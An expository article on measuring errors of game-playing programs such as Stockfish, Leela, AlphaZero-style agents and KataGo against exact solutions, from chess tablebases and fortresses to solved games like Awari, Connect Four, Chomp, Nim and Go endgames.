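Haque concludes that performance gets worse as the number of pieces increases. That may well be true, but a single five-piece ending is weak evidence for it, especially one chosen partly because it is difficult for people. Error rates also differ widely between endings with the same number of pieces. Without search, the strong network's error rate was about 40 times higher with pawn against pawn than with rook against rook.

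### Stockfish and Leela without search

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two programs on 18.4 million positions from 17 endings with three, four or five pieces. The five-piece positions were a 1% sample. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made a mistake in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela 0.29.

The difference between the two programs' error rates in won positions depends on the choice of endings. Rook against pawn, and bishop and knight against pawn, account for half of all Stockfish's mistakes. Without these two endings, Stockfish's error rate in won positions would be 0.90% and Leela's 1.09%. In drawn positions, Leela would still have the lower error rate, at 0.71% against Stockfish's 1.01%.

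With queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish made mistakes in 2,388 won positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of these, compared with 57.5% of the positions where Stockfish chose correctly. Taking the last pawn leaves Black with a bare king, and Sadmine and colleagues note that people rarely miss such a chance.

It is less clear which version of Stockfish these figures describe. The researchers wanted programs of similar strength and used an Elo rating of 2850 for both, because this was the highest rating available in the setting that limits Stockfish's strength. Stockfish plays much better without the limit. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692 and the original Stockfish an estimated 2747, though ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable.

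The limit may also have caused some of the mistakes directly. According to Haque, Stockfish selects weaker moves with a certain probability when it plays at a reduced skill level. If the 2850 setting worked this way in the experiment, some of the mistakes were part of the handicap and are not evidence about Stockfish's network.

A move "without search" is harder to define for Stockfish than for Leela. For Leela, a tester can take the policy network's first choice, but Stockfish's network only evaluates positions and does not output moves. A tester could use it to evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the best, or run Stockfish with the shallowest possible search. These methods can give different moves, and the second already includes some search. Sadmine and colleagues refer to Stockfish's policy but don't explain how they obtained its moves.

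Leela also played below its best. In the six four-piece endings that appear in both Alberta studies, its error rate without search was roughly four to thirty times as high as that of the strong network from 2021. This gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of positions.

The researchers also let both programs search 400 positions before choosing each move, in four groups of test positions where their results had differed most clearly. Search removed most of the mistakes, and Leela remained ahead. But a limit of 400 positions restricts Stockfish far more than Leela. In the tournament final that Maharaj and colleagues used for their comparison, Stockfish searched about a thousand times as many positions per second. At those speeds, Leela needs about three milliseconds to search 400 positions and Stockfish about three millionths of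 a second.

The study shows that both programs, in the configurations tested, choose losing or drawing moves in solved positions where a better move exists. It is weak evidence about which program plays endings better, and it does not give error rates for the 2025 and 2026 versions.

### How independent is the test?

Tablebase values come from the rules of chess, independently of Leela and Stockfish. However, the two programs may rely on the tablebases, which would affect how far their measured error rates apply to other positions.

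A program can consult tablebases while it plays. Maharaj and colleagues note that Leela supports them, and so does Stockfish. When Dann Corbit ran a Stockfish development version in March 2026, the start-up output showed that it had found 747 tables of wins, draws and losses with up to seven pieces. Corbit posted the output in Corbit and chrisw's forum thread *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (2026). A program with the right table can look up a move that keeps the game value, so it should make no mistakes in that ending. The mistakes in the Alberta experiments are therefore evidence that the programs were not using the tables to choose their moves.

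Tablebase influence through training is harder to rule out. Suppose Leela plays a game against itself, reaches a won ending with five pieces, and then blunders into a draw. In ordinary AlphaZero training, the recorded result $z$ is a draw, and the value network learns to rate the won position a little lower. A developer with a tablebase can replace the recorded draw with a win. The network then learns from the same source that the tester uses to grade it.

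Haque's thesis describes the networks as trained by self-play and doesn't mention corrections of this kind. If the developers did make them, the counted mistakes would still be mistakes, because the tablebase is right however the network was trained. But the error rates would be lower than in comparable positions that no tablebase covers, so nobody could use a rate of 0.23% with four pieces to estimate the rate with fourteen.

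In the Stockfish 17 announcement, the developers call Leela's open data essential for training their networks. An error in that data could therefore affect both programs, so when they agree on a move in an unsolved position, that is weaker evidence for the move than agreement between two separately trained programs would be.

Positions with too many pieces for any tablebase can still serve as tests if their answers are known. Forced checkmates are the simplest kind, because anyone can verify them by going through the opponent's replies.

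*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network that plays without search, describes a position where the network gave the player to move an 82.3% chance of losing, although a queen sacrifice on the back rank forces checkmate. The network gave that player a 100% chance of winning after the sacrifice, so looking one move ahead would have corrected the evaluation.

### Plaskett's puzzle

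A puzzle by the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen contains a much harder forced mate. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players in the press room of a tournament in Brussels. Only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it, during a break in a park. The position has 13 pieces, far too many for a tablebase.

Van Breukelen's original had a flaw that let Black escape checkmate, though White still won. If one of the Black knights starts on h8 instead of g5, White can force mate in 15 moves. White is well behind in material and begins by giving up nearly everything that is left:

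1. The White knight gives check on f6 and then on h5, and the Black king goes to g7 and g6.
2. The White bishop gives check on c2. Black's king takes the knight on h5.
3. White promotes a pawn to a queen on d8. Black's knight on h8 jumps to f7, where it attacks both the king and the new queen.
4. White's king goes to e6, the knight takes the queen with check, and the king steps to f5.

White now has only a king, a bishop and one pawn, but Black's king on h5 cannot move. White's king guards the three squares on the g-file, White's pawn guards h4, and a Black pawn occupies h6. Any bishop check is mate unless Black can block it or capture the bishop. Black can delay mate by promoting pawns to knights, which guard the squares the bishop needs, but the bishop keeps making new threats until Black runs out of defences. Few players would have found this solution, but a patient one can check it on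 a board.

Maharaj and colleagues gave the corrected version to both programs in 2021. Stockfish 14 searched nearly 1.9 billion positions on an ordinary processor and found the mate after about 24 minutes. Leela had not found it after searching 60 million positions. It still rated the winning first move at −5.60, equivalent to about a 5% chance of winning, and ranked promoting the pawn to a rook higher. The researchers estimated that Leela had received about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, assuming the tournament hardware is a fair match.

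The way Leela divided its search helps explain the failure. Its policy network gave the winning knight check a probability of 7.4% and a knight capture on e3 15.8%. Of the positions Leela then searched, 92.5% came after the capture and only 7.4%, about 4.4 million, came after the check. When the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a new search distributes its effort differently, but they suggest that Leela was not very far from the solution.

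From the position after the first move, Stockfish needed about 500 million. Leela chose which lines to search far more efficiently once it was given that move. The position was difficult for both programs because the bishop check on c2 gives up a knight when White is already behind, and the move shows no benefit until the search reaches the mate. Stockfish probably searches such a move less deeply at first, but it increases the depth step by step and eventually finds the mate.

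Programs related to Stockfish had solved the original version earlier. In 2018 the forum user MikeB reported in *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes* that one called McCain had succeeded. In February 2020 MikeB posted output from another, Black Diamond, which found the first move in about 20 seconds after searching about 2.4 billion positions. It consulted tablebases about 35 million times during the search. Tablebases help even with 13 pieces on the board, because many lines lead to endings that they cover.

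The 2021 result for Leela therefore applies only to one program at one search budget. Leela has since switched to a different kind of network, so a failure in 2021 does not predict how the current version would do.

### Fortresses

A *fortress* is a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw however long the stronger side tries to win. Fortresses suit this kind of test because people can sometimes prove that they hold without calculating every line.

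To prove that a fortress is a draw, as with drawn positions in a tablebase, it is enough to find a set of positions, none of them checkmate, that the opponent can never force the defender to leave. For a tablebase, the computer has to list the whole set, but some fortresses can be described in one sentence.

A good example is the position published under the name of the physicist Roger Penrose. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. Blocked pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by leaving the pawns alone and keeping the king on light squares, where the bishops can never attack it.

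In other cases the defender has to build the fortress first. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* describes a position in which White is hopelessly behind in material and must also sacrifice a bishop. White then makes four pawn moves with check, and a fifth pawn move locks the position completely. A person can see why this draws. According to ChessBase, programs playing White chose a different first move and lost.

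Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested programs on 53 fortresses and variations of the Penrose position. Their main concern was whether the program evaluated a position correctly, not just whether it chose a good move. With 20 minutes per position, the programs solved these shares:

| Program | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32% |
| AlphaZero | 45% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% |
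| Crystal 4.1, a relative of Stockfish | 58% |

All four play far better than any human, and even the best of them failed on about two fifths of the set.

The researchers then tested whether AlphaZero was incapable of solving such positions or had never encountered them in training. In a smaller training set-up, AlphaZero solved only about 4% of the set with a million simulations. When they started half of its training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, the share rose to 96%.

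AlphaZero's training did not carry over very far to new positions. After training on 36 of the positions, it solved 88% of the other 17, which were mostly variations of positions it had practised on. When the researchers held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved only 12% of them. This supports Haque and colleagues' tentative explanation for endgames, that a program trained on its own games is weak in positions those games seldom produce. It also shows how much a test result can change if the training includes close variations of the test positions.

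Fortresses occur in real games too. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a very bad position, set up a fortress and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3, roughly a 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves. The draw does not prove that the fortress was sound, because Stockfish may have missed a way through, but a hundred moves without progress make it very likely that the evaluation was wrong.

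Newer versions still have some trouble with such evaluations. In the forum thread from March 2026, a participant tried a study composed for the 2025 chess World Cup, in which White is to play and draw. Leela and a recent development version of Stockfish both found the correct first move, but evaluated the position as a draw only several moves further into the solution. Crystal 9, run with its tablebases switched off, had the correct first move from the start, but its evaluation fell to −3.00, a decisive advantage for Black, before settling on 0.00 after 45 seconds and almost two billion positions. All three programs would have passed a test that graded only the first move.

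## Fully solved games: Awari, Connect Four, Chomp and Nim

Chess tablebases cover only endgames. For some smaller games, computers can give the value of every position, so a tester can grade a program from its first move, even in the unusual positions that arise after both players have made mistakes.

### What a weak solution can grade

Checkers and Othello are only weakly solved. Jonathan Schaeffer's team completed the proof for checkers in 2007. According to *Strongly solved Ostle*, the team combined retrograde analysis with two kinds of forward search, one of them performed by Chinook, the team's superhuman checkers program.

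A weak solution need not show how to exploit an opponent's error, so if a program makes a poor move against the proof's strategy, the tester may be unable to tell whether that move changed the game value.

Takizawa's *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024) used Othello on a 6×6 board to measure how many positions a proof can leave out. The search for a weak solution examined 1.3 billion different positions. An attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage at 4.5 trillion, before getting past positions with 25 of the 36 discs, so the search examined fewer than one in 3,000 reachable positions.

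Takizawa proposes a compromise, the *semi-strong* solution, which gives the value of every position that can arise when one player follows a fixed perfect strategy and the other plays anything. For 6×6 Othello, this takes a table of 97 million positions. With it, a tester can let a program play against the perfect strategy and grade each of the program's moves. Unlike a strong solution, the table may not cover a game between two ordinary programs once both have left the fixed strategy, even if they left it with equally good moves.

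### Awari

Awari is an African game played on two rows of six pits, with four stones in each pit at the start. A player empties one of their own pits and drops the stones one by one into the pits that follow. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures them. Whoever captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins.

In *Awari Is Solved* (2002), Romein and Bal used retrograde analysis to compute the outcome of all 889 billion awari positions. The computation took 51 hours on 144 processors and showed that the game is a draw with perfect play. The tables also show that three replies to the opening move F4 hold the draw, two more than previously thought.

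Romein and Bal then looked up every move from a match between two champion-level programs, Marvin and Softwari, at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin had chosen a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although observers had expected nearly perfect play. Some of the errors were in the programs' prepared openings, as early as the third move. Both programs had complete tables for positions with up to 34 stones, so the games stopped there and the percentages cover only the harder part of the game.

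These figures use a stricter standard than whether a move changes the game value. Romein and Bal call a move wrong if it leads to fewer captured stones than possible, even if the player still wins. Their annotations mark 60 wrong moves in the eight games, but only 30 changed the result, 15 by each program. Each program made 194 moves, so about 92% of its moves preserved the game value.

Marvin won the last game despite making 13 wrong moves. Ten of them changed only the margin, but the other three turned a win into a draw. Each time, Softwari then made a mistake that returned the position to a win for Marvin. The original commentary was therefore wrong in putting Softwari at least two stones behind from its sixth move onwards.

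### Connect Four and the cost of a slower win

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a table that gives the value of every position, and it credits John Tromp with an earlier database of all positions with eight discs on the board. An ordinary search can solve any later position within seconds.

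Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents and graded them with an exact solver by Pascal Pons. The solver gives each move $a$ in a position $s$ a score. With $m$ discs already on the board, and with halves rounded down,

$$\sigma(s,a)=\begin{cases}\left\lfloor\dfrac{43-m}{2}\right\rfloor & \text{if } a \text{ wins at once}\\[2ex] -v(s_a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

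where $s_a$ is the position after the move and $v(s)$ is the highest score of any legal move in $s$. A positive score means a forced win, a negative score a forced loss, and 0 a draw.

The size of the score measures how quickly a player wins or loses. If there are ten discs on the board and a player can win immediately, the winning move scores 16. A move that forces the win one turn later scores 15. Kong and colleagues accept only moves with the highest score. They therefore count the slower win as an error, along with any move that hastens an unavoidable defeat, even though neither changes the game value.

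In 60 games that the agents played against themselves, 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5%) matched the solver's choice. Every game contained at least one error, and the first error came at about the second disc on average. On 56 positions reached by random moves, the agents matched the solver 33 times, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 71%.

The stricter standard makes a considerable difference. In 814 of the 2,165 positions, the player to move was already in a lost position, so no move could be a mistake. Kong and colleagues print one of the games in full, and it has eight errors in 39 moves. Five changed the result, two only hastened a certain defeat, and one delayed a win. Some of the 60 games may contain no mistake at all in the sense used here.

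But the two standards agree on the opening move. The starting position scores +1, the lowest score a win can have, so no winning first move can be slower than another. Only the centre column wins. In the printed game, the agent opened in the column next to the edge, which is a losing move.

### Chomp and Grundy numbers

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares, and the top left square is poisoned. On each turn, a player takes one square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square loses.

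Chomp is an *impartial* game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in every position. (Chess is not, because each player may move only their own pieces.) Every position in an impartial game has a *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number from 0 upwards that does not occur among the positions one move later. If $N(s)$ is the set of those positions,

$$g(s)=\operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \in N(s)\}$$

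where "mex" stands for "minimum excluded". A position is lost for the player to move exactly when $g(s)=0$.

A 2×2 board is small enough to work out by hand. The notation (2,1) means a position with two squares in the top row and one in the bottom row.

1. In (1), only the poisoned square is left. The player to move has lost, so the Grundy number is 0.
2. In (2), the only sensible move leads to (1). The smallest number other than 0 is 1, so the Grundy number is 1. The same goes for (1,1), two squares in a column.
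3. From (2,1), a player can move to (2) or to (1,1), and both have the number 1. The smallest number missing is 0, so (2,1) is lost.
4. From the full board (2,2), the moves lead to (2,1), (2) and (1,1), with the numbers 0, 1 and 1. The Grundy number is 2.

The first player should therefore take the bottom right square and leave (2,1). A solver does the same for larger boards and stores the numbers it has already computed. Kong and colleagues graded only moves from won positions and accepted any move to a position with Grundy number 0. Their standard matches the definition of a mistake here, since winning faster earns no bonus.

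On square Chomp boards, the first player wins by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. In the games that Kong and colleagues print for the 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the agent followed this strategy without error. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where copying doesn't work, the agents' first move was wrong in every game.

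### Training with the correct moves

Kong and colleagues then gave the agents some help. After each round of self-play, the solver listed the best moves in the positions that had occurred, and an extra term in training pulled the policy network towards them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=-\sum_a q(a\mid s)\log p(a\mid s)$$

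Here $p$ is the network's probability for each move, and $q$ divides nearly all the probability among the best moves. The search and the training of the value network did not change, and the agents could not use the solver during the test.

| Game | Training | Games without an error | Moves matching the solver | Sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
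| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The help made the agents much better at Chomp and somewhat better at Connect Four, where the first error now came after about five discs instead of one. Kong and colleagues also tried showing the Chomp agents the last three positions instead of only the current one, an idea Søren Riis had proposed for Nim, but it did not help.

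The results for the 10×11 board show why the choice of test positions matters. The agent played 60 perfect games from the starting position, but it got six of the 35 sampled positions wrong. Kong and colleagues suggest that it had little practice in such positions because its good play kept it away from them.

Self-play agents make errors partly because the value network learns from misleading results. In 117 of the 814 lost Connect Four positions, the player to move went on to win because the opponent also made a mistake. Misleading results can't explain all the errors, though, because when training included the solver's moves, the agents played better even though the share of such positions rose from 14% to 17%.

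### What small agents show about strong ones

Kong and colleagues describe their agents as strong but report no matches against people or other programs. The Connect Four agents trained on 14,000 games in total. They are not comparable with Leela or KataGo, since they usually go wrong within the first few discs of a game whose best opening move is well known. The experiment shows that AlphaZero's method does not automatically lead to perfect play, even in a fairly small game. It provides little evidence about how many mistakes remain after training on a much larger scale.

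Stronger Connect Four agents graded by the same solver would provide better evidence. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested several, including AlphaZero-style agents with up to 512 simulations per move and an independently written one with 600. The agents played against the solver from 406 openings, and a game counted as an error only if the agent got a worse result than the opening's game value, so slow wins were not counted as errors.

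The researchers also tried a simpler training method, based on the rule that defines game value. For each position, they trained the network to output the best of its own evaluations, for the player to move, of the positions one move later. Its evaluations were closer to the true values than those of the AlphaZero-style agents. Looking only one move ahead, with at most seven evaluations per move, it lost narrowly to the agent with 512 simulations.

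The two papers don't show which agents were stronger, because Boige and colleagues publish the error rates only as curves and use a different measure from Kong and colleagues. The agents were also small, and the largest took about two days to train, mostly on an old graphics card. Neither paper settles whether a Connect Four agent with far more training would still make mistakes.

### Nim and the problem of odd and even

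In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A heap of $n$ counters has Grundy number $n$. A position with several heaps can be evaluated by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and counting the ones in each column. The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when every column has an even number of ones.

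Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three columns are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move takes seven counters from the heap of nine. This leaves two, or 0010 in binary, and makes every column even.

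A person can learn this rule in a few minutes. Zhou and Riis argue in *Impartial Games* (2022) that it is very hard for a neural network, because the network has to learn *parity*, the difference between odd and even. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd. A person who can see all the heaps but one has no information about who is winning, whereas someone who sees most of a chessboard can usually make a good guess.

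A program can sometimes win without learning parity. Zhou and Riis describe a board with one heap of two counters and, say, a hundred heaps of one. The first player takes the heap of two. Every later move removes one counter, and the first player takes the last one. A program that has memorised the first move will always win, but it may be unable to evaluate other positions on the same board. Zhou and Riis use *champion* for a player that gets the best possible result from the starting position, and *expert* for one that finds the best move in every position.

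Researchers trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and then 13. The agents improved against their own earlier versions, but with seven heaps they soon stopped improving. On that board, the policy network's first choice was right hardly more often than a random move.

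Zhou and Riis report that their value network correctly classified 90% of positions as won or lost with five heaps, over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. Only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions with five heaps are lost, so a network that rated every position as won would also score 90%. With seven heaps, that constant answer would be right for about 94% of all positions, well above the value network's 50%.

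Search did not always make up for the network's errors. In the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. The search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and only about nine times in 4.2 million, which is more than a thousand simulations for every position in the game. Under the $Q+U$ rule, a move with a tiny policy probability gets only a small bonus, so the search may rarely return to it after a poor first evaluation.

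The agent also failed at the start of the seven-heap game. After 4.2 million simulations, the winning moves in the heaps of 11 and 13 had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. (The paper lists taking seven from the heap of nine as a third winning move, but the binary columns show that the right number is three.)

Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to test whether parity was to blame. In the first, they replaced the networks with plain tables with an entry for each position. On the five-heap board, the table chose the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network. This is fairly good evidence that the weak point was the network and not self-play. In the second, each player could take counters only from their own heaps, and the agent learned to play perfectly within ten rounds of training. That result is less convincing because the changed game is easier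 in every way, and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time.

The two researchers expect the same difficulty in impartial games generally. The Chomp results only partly support this, because the agents played well from the start on square boards, where copying the opponent is enough to win.

Chess is not an impartial game, but a composer can build a similar problem into it. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on an endgame in which the pawns on the left side work like a small game of Nim, while whoever has to move first on the right side loses. Leela's policy network gave a probability of 50.4% to advancing the a-pawn two squares, which loses, and only 20.7% to the winning move with the c-pawn. The value network ranked the two moves correctly, with a 90.3% chance of winning after the c-pawn's move and 18.4% after the a-pawn's. Leela's search settled on the winning move after examining only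 a few positions. In seven-heap Nim, by contrast, the value network rated the moves as nearly equal, so its ratings could not help the search correct the policy.

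## KataGo against an exact solver for Go endgames

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them by occupying every empty point next to their group. Under Japanese rules, players score one point for every empty point they surround and one for every stone they capture. White also receives extra points, the *komi*, to make up for moving second. The komi usually includes half a point, which rules out draws.

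Nobody has built endgame tablebases for Go. Haque and colleagues call chess a converging game, because captures reduce the number of pieces, and Go a diverging one. Chess games that began very differently can reach the same rook ending, whereas a Go board fills up and two long games almost never end with the same arrangement of stones. *Combinatorial Analysis of Go Endgame Positions* (McMillen, 2010) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any table.

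A program can still solve some late positions exactly, one at a time. By this stage many groups are safe, so the opponent could not capture them even with several moves in a row. Safe stones divide the undecided points into regions, and a move in one region has no effect on the others. A solver can therefore analyse each region separately and then combine the results.

### Adding up regions

The mathematics for combining them is *combinatorial game theory*, which John Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and others developed. It describes a region as

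$$G=\{G^L \mid G^R\}$$

where $G^L$ stands for the positions Black can reach with one move in the region and $G^R$ for those White can reach. A finished region is simply a number, positive if the points go to Black. An unfinished region has no single score, because the result depends on who plays there and when. Its *value* in this theory is the whole nested expression. (The game value of the full position, a win or a loss, is a different thing.)

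The *sum* of two regions is the position in which the player to move picks one of them and plays there:

$$G+H=\{G^L+H,\; G+H^L \mid G^R+H,\; G+H^R\}$$

The *incentive* of a move measures how much it improves the player's position. For Black it is $G^L-G$, and for White it is $G-G^R$. Incentives are themselves games, so they can't always be ranked by size. A move whose incentive is at least as large as all the others is optimal on the whole board.

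Corridors are the standard example. Suppose safe black stones enclose a row of $n$ empty points that is open to White at one end. If Black plays on the entrance, the corridor is closed and Black keeps $n-1$ points. If White plays there, a corridor of $n-1$ points remains. A corridor of one point is worth nothing to either player. Averaging the two outcomes gives these figures, which agree with those in Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go* (1994), as readers explain them in the forum discussion *Book Club*:

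| Length | If Black closes it | If White enters | Average | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 3 | 2 | ½ | 1¼ | ¾ |
| 4 | 3 | 1¼ | 2⅛ | ⅞ |

In general the average is $n-2+2^{1-n}$ and the gain is $1-2^{1-n}$, so the longest corridor is always the most urgent.

All three corridors can be combined on one board where everything else is settled, White is ahead by 3½ points elsewhere, and it is White's move. The corridors' averages add up to 3⅞. By a rule that McMillen takes from Berlekamp and Wolfe, this total rounds up if Black moves first and down if White does, so White should be able to hold Black to three points and win by half a point.

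White has only one move that achieves this:

- If White enters the corridor of four, there are two corridors of three and one of two. Black closes a corridor of three for two points, and White enters the other. Of the two corridors of two that remain, Black closes one for a point and White enters the other. Black has three points and loses.
- If White enters the corridor of three first, Black closes the corridor of four for three points. Two corridors of two remain, and Black gets one of them. Black has four points and wins.
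- If White enters the corridor of two first, Black again takes three points in the longest. White enters the corridor of three, and Black closes what is left of it for one more. Black has four points and wins.

If it is Black's move instead, closing any of the three corridors leads to four points, the best achievable score, so none of these moves is a mistake. Go researchers call all three *minimax optimal*. They call only closing the longest corridor *incentive optimal*, because it has the best incentive.

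### Decomposition search

Martin Müller of the University of Alberta turned this theory into an exact solver. The method, *decomposition search*, has six steps:

1. Find the stones and territories that are provably safe.
2. Treat each connected area of remaining points as a separate region.
3. Search the possible lines of play in each region. Include lines in which one player moves several times in a row, since the opponent may be playing elsewhere.
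4. Score the finished local positions and work backwards to the value of the region.
5. Calculate the incentive of every available move. If one is at least as good as all the others, play that move.
6. If there is no such incentive, run an ordinary full-board search, restricted to the moves whose incentives no other move beats.

Decomposition search examines far fewer positions than alpha-beta search because its work depends on the size of the regions, not on the number of ways to interleave their moves. The largest comparison in *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 2000) uses an endgame with six regions and 20 undecided points, for which alpha-beta search examined 464 million positions and decomposition search examined 48. On a problem with 29 regions and 89 undecided points, the solver found a perfect line of 62 moves in 1.1 seconds.

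Müller and Gasser (1996), in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames*, tested an early version of the solver on 103 small positions that Wolfe had analysed independently. Their values agreed with Wolfe's wherever best play didn't depend on a *ko*, a local fight in which the players could keep capturing and recapturing the same stone. A ko puts a loop into the local search, and the basic theory can't handle loops. Müller and Gasser therefore calculated one bound assuming Black wins every ko and another assuming White does, and if the two bounds agree, the ko doesn't affect the position's value.

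The method also needs walls that a program can prove safe, and most real positions don't have them until very late in the game. Even with perfect walls, adding up the local games can be slow. Wolfe cites a proof that sums of small local games are PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method for adding them up is unlikely to exist.

### The problems and the two networks

In *Analysing KATAGO*, presented at a conference in 2024, Husna and Müller (2025) used the solver to grade KataGo. They started from the 22 endgame problems at the back of *Mathematical Go*. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

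The researchers used four sets of positions:

- The *original* problems are the 22 from the book.
- The *modified* problems have the same local values, but Müller had rearranged the safe areas so that the solver could prove them safe.
- The *perfect games* set has 126 positions. The solver played nine of the modified problems to the end, and the researchers kept the position after each move.
- The *C.11 subsets* are 371 positions derived from the problem with 29 regions, with some of the regions turned into settled territory.

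They tested two networks, a small weak one and a much larger one that was among KataGo's strongest at the time. Each network played first without search and then with 100 visits. A move counted as correct if the solver listed it among the optimal moves. Because KataGo's choices vary from run to run, the percentages are averages over five runs:

| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
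|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The two larger sets are much easier than the book's problems, most of which have only one or two winning moves. Positions in the larger sets often have four to ten, and many have only a few undecided points left because the solver has already played out the difficult part.

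Some of the errors in the larger sets don't change who wins. When Black is to move, Black has already lost, and a wrong move only increases the margin. The one C.11 position that the strong network got wrong with 100 visits is of this kind, so the network made no mistakes in that set by the definition used for chess.

KataGo was much worse at finding the move with the best incentive. In C.11 positions where one incentive dominated, the strong network with 100 visits always chose a move that led to the best score, but only 73.8% of the time was it the move with the best incentive. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo looks for any win and has not learned small differences in the value of moves. That is a reasonable guess, though the three corridors show that a player may lose nothing by ignoring such differences.

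KataGo's game-losing errors tended to occur in positions with several long corridors of similar value, and it often chose to capture stones when another move was worth slightly more. In one modified problem, the strong network gave a losing move a probability 49 percentage points higher than the only winning move.

### Matches against the solver

In the matches, KataGo played White against the solver from 120 of the perfect games positions, all of them winning for White. It won 109 games (90.8%) and lost 11. The solver won all 120 when it played White. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) and Haque and colleagues give KataGo's search budget as 100 visits per move, but the later paper gives 500 for the same result.

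A program that chooses correctly 98.3% of the time can easily lose 9% of its games, because one mistake is enough to lose a game. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, five or six moves per game would produce that loss rate. However, the 11 losses may have fewer than 11 causes, because all the starting positions come from nine lines of play. A single weakness near the end of one line could lose several games that began at different points along it.

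KataGo won all 333 matches from the C.11 subsets.

### More search and fewer correct moves

Husna and Müller then doubled the search budget ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily, but it still solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

Leela also abandoned some winning chess moves as it searched longer, but those searches would have taken a fraction of a second on tournament hardware. KataGo's largest search took more than two minutes per position, so too little search time is a less convincing explanation for its errors.

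The decline was modest and could easily be chance. Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. If that was the spread on a set of 22 problems, an average over five runs has a standard error of around four to six percentage points, or about one problem. In their later talk, Haque and colleagues say that more search brought small, inconsistent improvements. The firmer result is that about a thousand times as much search left many of the problems unsolved.

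One of them is problem C.3, where White's only winning move is K1. The policy network gave K1 a probability of about 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. KataGo switched between those three as the search grew and never chose K1, even with more than 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further search went to the losing move F11. KataGo put White's chance of winning at between 30% and 34%, whichever of these moves it considered, although the correct figure for K1 is 100%.

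In the modified version of C.11, KataGo erred in the other direction. Four moves win, and KataGo began to choose one of them, P9, after about 1,600 visits. With a longer search it switched to C5, which loses. Its estimates were high for winning and losing moves alike, so its earlier choice of P9 was close to a lucky guess.

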